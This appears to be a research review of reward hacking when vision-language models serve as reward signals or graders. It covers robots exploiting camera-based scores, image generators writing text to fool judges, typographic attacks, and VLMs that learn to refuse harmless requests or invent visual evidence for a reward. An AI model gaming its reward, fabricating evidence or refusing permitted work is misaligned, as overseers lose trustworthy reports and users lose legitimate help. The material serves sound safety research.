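Sikchi and colleagues are therefore right that VLM rewards can be hacked, but almost any reward that isn't a perfect stand-in for the true one can be hacked too. Skalse and colleagues stress that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who built flawed proxy rewards by hand and trained agents on them. Hacking occurred in five of nine settings, although the proxies in the other four were almost certainly hackable as well.

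Reversed pairs also occur in distribution matching, so they don't distinguish it from reward maximisation. If the demonstrator always has the nut on the peg, an agent that splits its time evenly between A and B is at a squared distance of 0.5 from the target. If the agent moves to 45 percent A, 27.5 percent B and 27.5 percent C, the distance shrinks to about 0.45, but the true return also falls from 0.5 to 0.45. This value inversion occurs even with a perfect target, though it matters little because the distance is still smallest when the agent is always in A. Inversions also matter little for the VLM reward with B at 0.2, because its maximum is at A too. For either kind of objective, it is more useful to know where training ends up than whether a reversed pair exists.

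Training on a proxy roughly follows the proxy's gradient, and a small step in that direction lowers the true return only if the gradients of the proxy and true returns are more than 90 degrees apart. So every step of training can raise the true return even if there are pairs of policies all around the current one that the two returns rank in opposite order.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out an exact condition for a related case, in which a language model learns from a checker that accepts or rejects its answers. They assume that the checker accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. Let p be the share of answers it accepts and q the share of wrong answers among those. The reward is then p, and the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). In their idealised model of training, where the reward never falls, there is a stretch in which reward rises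 and correctness falls exactly if, at some moment,

p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p).

The left side is the correctness lost because a larger fraction of accepted answers are wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained because the checker accepts more answers. Suppose p rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while q rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The share of correct answers then falls from 0.40 to 0.36. If p had risen to 0.7, the share of correct answers would have grown to 0.42, even though the same fraction of accepted answers would be wrong. This description applies to a VLM that labels episodes as successes or failures, as long as it misses no real successes.

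The condition includes q, which can't be determined from the training run. Moya and colleagues prove that the complete record of training, including every answer, label and gradient, would look the same whether or not some of the accepted answers were wrong, so no monitor that relies on this record alone can detect the hacking. For VLM rewards, a rising reward curve is therefore weak evidence of progress on the task, and an experiment needs a separate measure of success, such as the simulator's state or a person's judgment of the videos.

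## How policies exploit vision-language rewards in control and robotics

Researchers can find errors in a VLM reward without training an agent by scoring recordings of failed attempts. If some of these recordings score highly, the reward is misleading. An agent exploits these errors when training moves it towards them, so that it collects more reward without getting better at the task. Misleading scores are much easier to demonstrate than exploitation, and the same paper often reports both.

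### Similar words, different outcomes

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) investigated why agents trained with VLM rewards often did worse than agents that simply explored. They suspected false-positive rewards, and examined whether these came from using cosine similarity to compare an instruction with the agent's behaviour.

"Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share almost all their words, so their embeddings can be close together even though the results are very different. Huang and colleagues call this state entanglement. They use the term composition insensitivity for a weakness with multi-part instructions. An agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine may score highly after only picking up the tool. If it is told to switch off a machine before servicing it, doing both in the wrong order may score about as well as doing them in the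 right one.

To test for these weaknesses, they took recordings with matching instructions and altered one or the other so that they no longer matched. They reversed the frames, or changed "do" to "do not" in the instruction. They also joined two recordings end to end, joined their instructions in the same order, and then swapped the order or removed half in either the recording or the instruction. The scores should have dropped sharply, but they stayed high, even though the team had fine-tuned the VLM with similar mismatched pairs as negative examples.

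In one of these tests, the recording shows two tasks and the instruction names only the first. A high score is reasonable there because the agent has done what the instruction asked. High scores in the other tests are harder to justify, since a recording of an agent climbing down a ladder shows it climbing up when played backwards. But no agent was learning from these scores, so the tests show only that the signal is misleading.

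### Worse than no help

Huang and colleagues then trained agents in three games that rarely give rewards of their own. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, the agent has to jump between ropes and ladders to fetch a key. In the Minigrid task, the agent walks through a grid of rooms and touches several objects in a given order.

The agents received a walkthrough one instruction at a time. A fine-tuned CLIP model scored their behaviour against the current instruction, and the program moved to the next one once the rewards for that instruction totalled 2. False positives could therefore also advance the walkthrough past a step the agent had never completed. One reward model, Pixl2R, scored a single frame, and another, ELLM-, scored a short sequence of frames. For comparison, an agent trained with DEIR received no instructions,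 only a bonus for observations new to it.

The scores below combine the success rates on all of a game's sub-tasks, and higher is better. All agents used the same learning algorithm, PPO. BiMI is the remedy Huang and colleagues propose.

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR (novelty) | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
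| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R and DEIR | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| ELLM- and DEIR | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| ELLM- with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI, and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM- with BiMI, and DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

The agent did worse with either VLM reward than with no added reward, although the difference in Montezuma is tiny. In Minigrid, an agent with the novelty bonus scored 55.5, and adding Pixl2R's rewards lowered its score to 17.3.

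A low score doesn't prove exploitation, because the agent may have failed for other reasons. In Crafter, part of the problem was the walkthrough, which led towards mining a diamond and had no advice for a zombie attack. In Minigrid, the VLM also missed many real successes, probably because the abstract shapes don't resemble the photographs CLIP learned from.

Maps of where the agents received rewards provide better evidence. In Montezuma, the agents collected rewards over large parts of the room, even for falling off cliffs. Huang and colleagues also observed that agents tended to settle for the easiest rewarded actions, such as moving in one direction, and neglected more complex ones that required good timing. This is active exploitation, since the agents' behaviour had adapted to the reward errors.

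Ordinary validation would not have predicted the problem. In Crafter, about 98 percent of the rewards that the fine-tuned models gave on test recordings were correct, but those recordings came from expert players, and a learning agent gets into situations that experts avoid. The experiments were also limited by their use of CLIP, an old model, and by having only about 300 recordings to fine-tune it for Montezuma. The team stopped training on Montezuma after 8 million frames, while mastering the game takes roughly a billion, so the scores compare only early progress.

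### Why false positives do more damage

Huang and colleagues argue that false positives hurt more than false negatives, and part of their case is mathematical. They treat the VLM reward as a basis for an estimate h(s) of how much true reward the agent can still collect from state s. Let V\*(s) be the amount that the best policy would collect. An existing theorem on learning with such estimates says that the loss they cause is at most (1 − β)γ(U + O), where

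U = the expected sum of (βγ)ᵗ⁻¹ (V\*(sₜ) − h(sₜ)) along the best policy's path,

O = the expected sum of γᵗ⁻¹ (h(sₜ) − Ṽ\*(sₜ)) along the agent's own path.

A higher β gives the estimates less weight (at β = 1 the agent ignores them), and Ṽ\* is the best achievable value when the reward includes them. Underestimates increase U, which depends on a path that the agent's choices don't affect, while overestimates increase O, and the agent can change its path to pass through more of them. This creates a feedback loop in which false rewards lead the agent to more false rewards. O is at most zero if the estimates are pessimistic, meaning that h never exceeds the reward from the agent's best next action plus the estimate for the state it leads to. A single overestimate can break this condition.

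The argument compares upper bounds, and a higher bound allows a larger loss but doesn't guarantee one. Low estimates also do harm through U. Answering the question therefore requires experiments, and Huang and colleagues ran two using artificial rewards based on the agent's position, which was taken directly from the game.

In one, they either deleted some of the correct rewards or added small incorrect ones, worth 0.1 each and paid only once. The incorrect rewards lowered the final score more. The other experiment used three rooms of Montezuma and a novelty bonus called RND:

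| Rewards in addition to the game's own | Agents that reached the exit |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Perfect instruction rewards | 100% |
| RND | 100% |
| RND and perfect instruction rewards | 100% |
| RND and small rewards for coming near each target | 73.3% |
| RND and instruction rewards in any order | 16.7% |

When the agent could earn instruction rewards in any order, it kept pursuing the last instruction, "walk left to the door", without the key that opens the door. The agent clearly exploited its reward, though the reward was artificial and did not come from a VLM.

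False negatives did little harm only when the RND novelty bonus kept the agent exploring. Huang and colleagues treat the run with RND alone as the extreme case of false negatives, since it contains no instruction rewards, and it did better than either run with false positives. In the top two rows of the table, which had no novelty bonus, no agent got out when instruction rewards were missing, while every agent got out when they were perfect.

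### Paying once, and less for frequent signals

BiMI, short for Binary Mutual Information, makes the reward more cautious in two ways. It replaces the continuous similarity score with a single payment when the score passes a threshold q. Huang and colleagues set q using correct pairs of recording and instruction, aiming to recognise at least 90 percent of them. They also subtract p, the share of time steps at which the VLM judged the same instruction fulfilled during the previous round of training:

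reward = max(1[score ≥ q] − p, 0)

The bracket is 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. If the VLM detects "climb the ladder" in 30 percent of time steps, the reward drops from 1 to 0.7, because a signal this frequent probably isn't tracking ladders.

BiMI tripled Pixl2R's score in Minigrid, and in Montezuma it gave agents far fewer rewards for falling off cliffs. Performance got worse in Crafter because agents there have to drink water repeatedly, and BiMI penalises repetition. On its own, BiMI did worse in all three games than the novelty bonus, which ignores the instructions. Combining the two did much better than the bonus alone in Montezuma, about equally well in Minigrid, and considerably worse in Crafter.

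### One camera and a missing dimension

In FetchReach, a simulated robot arm must move its gripper to a red target. A small student experiment replaced the usual reward with scores from Gemma-3, an open model from Google, based on images from a single camera.

Before training, the correlation between the score and the gripper's true closeness to the target was 0.6 when the two were at the same depth and −0.2 when they were at different depths. During training, the agent learned to line up the gripper with the target in the camera image, usually without reaching it. Over 100 random targets, more than 80 percent of the gripper's final positions lay in a narrow corridor along the camera's line of sight, but only 7 percent of attempts reached the target.

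This is reward hacking in the practical sense, since the reward was high and the task remained undone. But the reward didn't have to favor the wrong depth for this to happen. If a reward contains no information about depth, every point along the camera's line of sight scores about the same, and the gripper will stop wherever is easiest to reach. In the nut example, by contrast, training would have led the robot away from success.

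As a remedy, half of the parallel simulations rendered the scene from the front and the other half from the side. The two lines of sight cross only at the target, so a gripper that floats in front of it in one picture is visibly off to one side in the other. The corridor disappeared and the success rate rose to 41 percent. Success required finishing within 0.05 units of the target, and 95 percent of all attempts finished within 0.12 units. The second view removed this exploit but didn't make the reward precise. The experiment covers one task and few training runs, as each run took about 35 hours.

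People make the same mistake. The human judges in OpenAI's grasping experiment surely knew what grasping involves, but they had only one view, in which a gripper hovering in front of an object can look the same as one touching it. OpenAI's white lines, like the second camera, improved the image rather than the judge. A more capable judge would help if it could make better use of shadows and relative size, but some images don't contain enough information to tell whether the gripper is touching the object.

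### Rewriting the instruction

The clearest case of exploitation in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* is the Assemble-Nut robot, whose VLM reward rose during training while its true success stayed at zero. This happened even though the agent started from a policy that imitated expert demonstrations.

Gumbsch and colleagues respond by changing the instruction and leaving the VLM as it is. Their method, Demo2Reward, needs a few demonstrations with labels that mark when the task is complete. It cuts each one into clips that all begin at the start and end one step later each time, so most clips show an unfinished task. A second VLM receives the current instruction, one labelled demonstration, the error rates and five misjudged clips, and writes a new instruction. If the new version scores better on the clips, it replaces the old one. A search lasts 100 rounds, and its objective is

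share of unfinished clips rated 0 + 0.01 × share of finished clips rated 1.

The weight of 0.01 makes false positives a hundred times as important as missed successes. In PickPlace-Can, where a robot puts a can into a container, the original instruction produced false positives on 26.1 percent of unfinished clips and recognised every finished one, scoring 0.739 + 0.01 = 0.749. The best new instruction produced no false positives and recognised 68.8 percent of finished clips, scoring 1.007. An instruction that produced a 0 for every clip would score exactly 1, almost as high, and searches that found one rarely went on to find a better instruction. The team therefore ran ten searches per task and kept the best result.

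| Task | Finished clips recognised, before and after | False positives, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| PickPlace-Can | 100%, 68.8% | 26.1%, 0% |
| NutAssembly-Square | 33.3%, 6.7% | 1.4%, 0% |
| Assemble-Nut | 0.6%, 14.9% | 5.3%, 0% |
| Stick-Pull | 0%, 41.3% | 0%, 0% |

The Assemble-Nut row helps explain why that robot failed completely. With the original instruction, an unfinished clip was almost nine times as likely to earn a reward as a finished one, so the agent had an incentive not to finish.

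These percentages measure the signal, and they probably overstate its quality. Gumbsch and colleagues measured them on the same three demonstrations that guided the search. All the clips also come from attempts that eventually succeeded, so none shows a failure that a learning agent might produce, such as holding the nut in front of the camera. A rate of 0 percent on such clips is weak evidence about the rate during training.

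Policy performance is a better test of the instructions. In PickPlace-Can and NutAssembly-Square, policies trained with the new instructions consistently outperformed those trained with the originals. The NutAssembly-Square result is more informative because the policy improved even though the reward model recognised only one finished clip in fifteen with the new instruction. This supports the view that a rare but reliable reward is better than a frequent but unreliable one.

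On four tasks from MetaWorld, a set of simulated tabletop problems, the new instructions raised success by up to 40 percent, and in one task the policy did almost as well as it did with true rewards. Even with true rewards, success rates peaked at only about 60 to 80 percent. Fewer false positives can't fully explain the gains, because the original Stick-Pull instruction produced none on the clips. It also produced no true positives, so an agent trained on it would probably have stalled for lack of reward.

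Gumbsch and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to put a lid on a pot, using ten demonstrations to search for a new instruction. After about 100 episodes, the success rate, averaged over three runs, was 20 percent higher with the new instruction than with the original, and similar to the rate with a hand-written success check. These results show that false positives damaged learning on real hardware, but they are weaker evidence of exploitation than the Assemble-Nut curves, which show reward and success diverging.

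Some of the new instructions are strange. One describes a blue stick as red, and another requires a green dot near the coffee machine. An instruction for closing a box requires lifting the box off the table, which isn't part of the task. The lid instruction rules out success while the gripper still touches the lid, whereas the hand-written check looked only at the position of the end of the arm. Gumbsch and colleagues think such wording fits how the VLM perceives the scene. The wording may also reflect accidents of a few demonstrations, and they warn that an instruction could fail if the visual conditions change. Alternative instructions for two of the tasks led to similar success rates, so the odd wording didn't visibly hurt performance on those tasks.

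### Forty tasks from scratch

Experiments on a handful of tasks can't show whether exploitation is a common failure. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, trained robots on 40 tasks in four simulators and on a real arm, starting each time from random actions. The only reward was a VLM's running estimate of progress. They compared several general models with their own model, SOLE-R1, which describes in words what has changed before it estimates progress.

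Policies trained on SOLE-R1's rewards succeeded at least half the time on 24 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5's rewards and 5 for Gemini's. For each failed task, Schroeder and colleagues compared the VLM's estimate of progress with the true progress. If both were low, the reward had been too weak to learn from. If the estimate was high but true progress was low, they counted the failure as reward hacking. Most failures with GPT-5 and the Gemini models were reward hacking, while those with SOLE-R1 more often came from weak rewards.

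They also watched 100 recordings and sorted the errors by type. GPT-5's most common error, at 42 percent, was reporting success when the images contradicted it, for instance by mistaking a gripper that covered an object for one that had lifted it. The figure for SOLE-R1 was 9 percent. Its most common error, at 34 percent, was missing brief events such as a first touch or the release of a latch.

One experiment suggests that the overestimates come from a lack of realistic failures in the training data. When the team removed these failures from SOLE-R1's robot videos and kept only near-expert attempts, some with segments played backwards, policies exploited the resulting reward much more, learning to hover near objects or line up with them. A model trained mostly on successful attempts gets little training in distinguishing an arm that is about to grasp a handle from one that will just stay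 beside it.

The overall pattern is good evidence of exploitation, but the counts are less reliable. Schroeder and colleagues measure reported progress by the highest estimate in each episode, so one large overestimate can make a failure look like hacking. They also compared their own product with its competitors, and each result on the real arm comes from one training run.

### The wrong drawer

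A policy can exploit its reward even as its success rate rises. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already slightly open. The reward came from Robometer, a VLM trained to judge robot videos. Over five runs, the success rate rose by an average of 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. When the reward came instead from the simulator's report of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change well within the margin of error. RoboReward-8B, the grading model from Lee and colleagues, had the same effect as Robometer.

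The team then ran the policies on a real arm without further training, with 120 trials for each row:

| Policy | Opened the right drawer | Failed by opening the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's success signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on re-rendered images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

If the true reward is 1 for opening the right drawer and 0 for anything else, this isn't reward hacking in the practical sense, because the robot got better at the task. But if opening the wrong drawer is as bad as opening the right one is good, the 10.9-point rise in wrong-drawer openings in simulation cancels the 10.2-point rise in right-drawer openings. Training with the simulator's signal, using the same starting policy and method, caused no such rise in wrong-drawer openings, so Luo and colleagues can attribute it to the VLM reward.

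Before training, Robometer's average score was slightly higher for successes (0.64) than for wrong-drawer failures (0.61). The average over all attempts was only 0.32, because most failed attempts barely moved anything and scored very low. The robot could therefore raise its reward by opening either drawer instead. Luo and colleagues derive a rule for training that stays close to the initial policy. An outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average of the attempts it can replace. Here it can replace any attempt, so wrong-drawer failures become more common because 0.61 is far above 0.32.

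The usual accuracy check doesn't reveal this. If we pick one success and one failure at random, Robometer scores the success higher 85 percent of the time. When the failure is a wrong-drawer failure, that figure drops to 54 percent, barely better than chance. These made up only about 17 percent of the failures, and Robometer was right about 91 percent of the time on the rest, so the overall average is still about 85 percent (0.17 × 54 + 0.83 × 91).

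Luo and colleagues also used their rule to predict the results of training on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy took the place of stacking the red cube, and only the scores of those two outcomes mattered. In one arrangement, stacking the decoy scored 0.67 and stacking the red cube scored 0.55. Training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20 to 69 percent, as predicted. In two other arrangements, where the rule predicted no increase, wrong stacks fell from 18 percent to zero. The rule was right in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training.

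After each attempt, their remedy copies the simulator's state, moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to where it started, and renders the images again for Robometer. In the new images, a robot that opened the upper drawer appears to have achieved nothing, and its average score falls from 0.61 to 0.19. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. A cruder rule, which cancelled the reward whenever another object moved, failed because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers too.

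Re-rendering works only when training happens in a simulator. On a real robot, the rule can still serve as a warning if someone watches and labels one batch of the initial policy's attempts. Luo and colleagues used 120 to 512 attempts for this check, compared with 5,040 in a single training run.

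## Exploited vision-language rewards in image generation

A robot can exploit a VLM reward only by producing scenes that its arm, the objects and the camera allow. An image generator has no such limits, because its only output is the picture and it sets the colour of every pixel.

### From noise to a score

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until a picture remains. Pretraining on captioned images teaches them to produce pictures like the ones in the data. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to train such a generator further on a reward. They treat each denoising step as an action. The state consists of the prompt, the half-finished picture and the step number, and the action is the slightly cleaner picture that comes next. After 50 steps, a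 scorer rates the finished picture x against the prompt c, and all earlier steps earn nothing. The generator's expected reward is

J = Σₓ p(x | c) r(x, c)

where p(x | c) is the probability that it produces picture x. This is the weighted sum from the robot example with pictures in place of states, so a generator that always produces the one highest-scoring picture attains the maximum. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point this out in a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, to explain why trained generators tend to lose variety.

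During training, the generator produces a batch of pictures, and the algorithm makes the steps that led to the better ones more probable. Each picture is judged against the others for the same prompt, because Black and colleagues rescale the rewards for each prompt to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a prompt has two pictures that score 0.70 and 0.66, their rescaled rewards are +1 and −1, the same as if they had scored 0.9 and 0.1. A tiny but consistent error in the scorer can therefore have a large effect on training.

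An image generator can set all 786,432 colour values in a 512 by 512 pixel picture without having to depict a scene that could exist. Wang and colleagues report that maximising a score can produce oversaturated colours, fine grid patterns and even blank images. A robot could hardly produce a grid pattern across its own camera image. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) treats the problem as one of robustness, closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network's output badly wrong. Some training methods compute how the score would change with each pixel and adjust the generator accordingly, which can lead the generator directly to such weaknesses.

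Pretraining is the main restraint on reward exploitation. The generator starts out producing ordinary pictures, and the method of Black and colleagues trains it only on pictures it has produced, so training can reinforce an exploit only after the generator has produced one by chance.

### Eight turtles and the word "sixx"

Black and colleagues built one of their rewards from LLaVA, an open VLM. LLaVA answers the question "what is happening in this image?", and a language network measures how much of the prompt's meaning the answer covers. For prompts about animals riding bikes, playing chess or washing dishes, training with this reward made the pictures match the prompts much better, including for "a dolphin riding a bike", which the generator had never depicted correctly before training. Nearly all the pictures also turned into cartoons, although nobody had requested that style. Black and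 colleagues suspect that LLaVA may recognise cartoons more easily, or that the pretraining data mostly showed such scenes as illustrations.

The same reward failed when the prompts asked for a certain number of animals. The generator learned to write something like the number into the picture instead of drawing that many animals. In one example, the words "sixx ttutttas" appear above eight turtles. LLaVA treated the text as evidence of the number, so the picture earned a high reward despite having two extra turtles.

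The way the reward compares sentences may have made this easier. It measures recall, meaning how much of the prompt reappears in the description, and does not penalize anything else in the description. If LLaVA had mentioned that the picture contained writing, the score would hardly have dropped.

This is reward hacking in the practical sense, and the exploit emerged during training. But Black and colleagues present it as an example and don't report how often it happened or how the true count changed during training. They also saw counting problems with ImageReward, a scorer built on the vision-language model BLIP. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", a separate measure of visual appeal began to fall within 25,000 queries to the reward.

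They worked around this by looking at the images and picking the last version of the generator from before the decline. Because hacking gets worse as optimisation goes on, *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026), which proposes a remedy based on the distribution of images, compares methods at equal reward.

### Typographic attacks

A typographic attack misleads a model by putting words into an image. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such attacks work on ordinary photographs. Nine people took 1,162 photographs, each showing an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated word, such as a clock with a note that reads "taxi". The team also made a copy of each photograph with the writing covered up. The models had to choose between the object and the word on the note.

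| Model | Correct with the writing covered | Correct with the writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

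Accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 CLIP-type models. This is a concern for rewards based on the similarity between an image and a sentence, because the test used the same cosine similarity. Online pictures of taxi signs often come with text about taxis, so reading text in images probably helped CLIP during training.

VLMs that generate text have the same weakness. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) notes that many of them still use CLIP to process images. Both LLaVA models in the table use the CLIP model in the first row, and the one with the larger language model resists the attack much better. But Llama 3.2 Vision got only 71 percent right despite its 90 billion parameters.

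A sticky note with a random word is a weak attack. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) also tested images with misleading text that a VLM had tailored to the picture. GPT-4.1-mini answered correctly on 99 percent of the sticky-note photographs but on only 55 percent of the images with tailored text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B dropped from 90 to 17 percent, and InternVL3.5-8B from 79 to 4.5 percent. The two sets contain different questions, so the text may not explain the whole difference. The tailored attacks better represent the images a grader scores during training, because training reinforces any writing that raises the generator's score.

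These models date from 2025, and most of the vulnerable ones are small. But small models are attractive as graders because a grader has to score every picture in a training run.

Lu and colleagues found that the attacks depended much more on what the text meant than on how it looked. On a sample of attacked images, two VLMs answered correctly 57 percent of the time on average. Blurring, rotating or otherwise restyling the text raised this to 65 percent, while removing or replacing its meaning raised it to 87 percent, close to the 89 percent on clean images. Their defence therefore makes two copies of the image, replaces suspicious text with a different irrelevant word in each, and accepts the new answer only if the copies agree. It corrected 68 to 75 percent of the errors the attacks caused, and made about 1 percent or less of the right answers wrong. Applied to a reward model, the defence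 would require several extra queries per picture and could also remove writing that the prompt had asked for, such as the name on a shop sign.

### Writing the prompt on the picture

In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had VLMs grade pictures, a different task from choosing between "clock" and "taxi". They generated 500 pictures that matched their prompts to varying degrees, altered them in ways that shouldn't improve the match, and asked the VLMs to grade both versions. Writing the full instruction on the picture raised the average grade from every VLM they tested, in all five kinds of scene. For indoor scenes, GPT-4o's average rose from 1.14 to 1.64, and LLaVA-1.5-13B's rose from 1.11 to 2.30. GPT-4.1's averages rose less, by 4 to 7 percent.

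Changes that added no text to the pictures also raised grades. A black border raised GPT-4.1-mini's grades for indoor scenes by 17 percent, and boxes drawn around the objects raised GPT-4o's by 80 percent. When Hwang and colleagues told GPT-4.1-mini to ignore superficial changes, the effect of an instruction written in the picture fell only from 5.8 to 5.3 percent. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't help either. Comparing two pictures was no safer than grading one. In four of the five kinds of scene, a set of pictures that had tied with or lost to another set beat it after being altered.

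Like the tests on recorded robot behaviour, this experiment measures errors in the reward signal, because no generator was trained on the grades. But a generator can draw a border or write a sentence much more easily than it can fix a complicated scene. The generator in the turtle experiment could barely spell and still got higher rewards by writing text in its images. One that renders text well should be able to exploit the reward more easily.

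### Extra limbs and bright colours

Writing is only one way to fool a scorer. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro on several common rewards and tracked what happened to the others. They used three scorers:

- HPS, an earlier relative of HPSv3, is a version of CLIP fine-tuned to predict which pictures people prefer.
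- Grounding DINO is an object detector that checks whether the things named in the prompt are present.
- ORM is a fine-tuned VLM that judges whether the picture matches the prompt.

Training ran for about 3,000 steps on HPS, Grounding DINO and ORM separately, and on HPS and Grounding DINO together. Each reward mostly improved its own kind of score. Training on HPS raised scores for preference and beauty but worsened the match with the prompt, while training on Grounding DINO or ORM had roughly the opposite effect. HPS led to garish, oversaturated colours, whereas Grounding DINO and ORM led to simple scenes with the objects in the middle. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO made the results more balanced but left the colours unrealistic.

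All four runs produced physically impossible things, such as duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why the rewards didn't prevent this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair were for the same prompt, but people had judged only one of them to be free of such flaws.

| Scorer | Sound picture scored higher | Tie | Flawed picture scored higher |
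|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS did little better than chance at scoring the flawed picture lower. Grounding DINO and ORM rarely scored it higher, but they usually gave both pictures the same score. Once a detector has found a cow, a fifth leg may not lower the score. A reward that scores both pictures the same doesn't train the generator to avoid the flaw.

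ArtifactReward, in the last row, is the remedy that Hong and colleagues propose. It asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts and uses the probabilities of the two possible answers:

reward = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

An automatic search rewrites the question using about 200 labelled pictures, while the model's weights stay fixed. Gumbsch and colleagues did much the same with their robot instructions. The question began as a single line about unrealistic artifacts. The final version lists irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and excludes deliberate artistic styles. With ties counted as half correct, ArtifactReward ranked 80 percent of the pairs correctly, compared with 68 percent for ImageReward, the best of the eight existing scorers tested.

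Adding ArtifactReward to the training reward improved realism. On WISE, a benchmark graded by GPT-4o, the 1-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro scored 0.45 for realism after training on HPS alone and 0.58 after training on both HPS and ArtifactReward. Its beauty score fell from 0.61 to 0.55, partly because the colours became less extreme. Realism also rose with every other reward tested.

But the untrained 1-billion-parameter model had scored only 0.36 for realism, so by GPT-4o's grades, training on HPS alone had still made its pictures more realistic, despite the artifacts. The case for reward hacking is stronger for the 7-billion-parameter version. Training it on HPS raised beauty from 0.55 to 0.65 but lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47 and slightly weakened the match with the prompt. The weighted total fell from 0.469 to 0.451, so this run also meets the stricter definition of Laidlaw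 and colleagues if we take the untrained generator as the reference policy and the benchmark as the true reward. With ArtifactReward, the total rose to 0.488.

GPT-4o is a questionable stand-in for the true reward, given how it responded to boxes and writing in Hwang and colleagues' experiment. ArtifactReward is also a VLM reward, and it ranked the flawed picture higher in 39 of 202 pairs, so longer training could exploit it too.

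*GDRO* (2026) includes human judgements of a similar failure, though the reward there came from text recognition rather than a VLM. People compared pictures from four generators and chose the one that best matched the prompt. They chose the generator trained most heavily to render text 9.5 percent of the time, compared with 26.7 percent for the generator without this training.

### When the VLM is the one in training

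"Multimodal reward hacking" can also refer to a VLM that learns to exploit a reward from another source. The VLM is then the model being trained, like the robot or the image generator, and the grader may be a simple program that doesn't take the image as input.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied reward hacking in Qwen3-VL models of four sizes. Given a picture and a question, the models had to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. One reward scored only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. An answer-aware reward also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A third version added points for mentioning things in the picture, also by matching keywords. A much larger VLM, Qwen3-VL-235B, then judged which responses showed reward hacking.

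Yao and colleagues sort the failures into three categories. In decision hacking, the model refuses harmless requests because refusals earn high rewards. In evidence hacking, it mentions visual details that have no basis in the picture. In reward-form hacking, it settles on a template that scores well regardless of the question. For questions with a clear right decision, the table gives the share of responses that the judge classified as hacking.

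| Model size (parameters) | Form only | With answer keywords | With answer and image keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked the reward less, but most of the improvement came before 8 billion parameters. Going from 8 to 32 billion lowered the hacking rate under the form-only reward by less than a point, while switching the 32-billion model to the answer-aware reward lowered it by more than six points. Even at that size, the form-only reward made 55 percent of responses worse than before reinforcement learning. With answer keywords, 26 percent were still worse, although the average response improved.

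The study also tested whether training had caused the failures or only failed to remove them. In several settings, including both of these rewards at 2 and 32 billion parameters, hacking was more common among responses whose reward had risen than among responses overall, so training was selecting for it. The results come from a single family of models, and a VLM rather than people judged which responses were hacking.

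The table compares different sizes of the model being graded, and the rewards were fixed rules about form and keywords. It therefore doesn't show that larger VLMs make safer graders. A 32-billion-parameter VLM that rarely games a keyword rule might still give full marks to an image of eight turtles with the word "six" above them.

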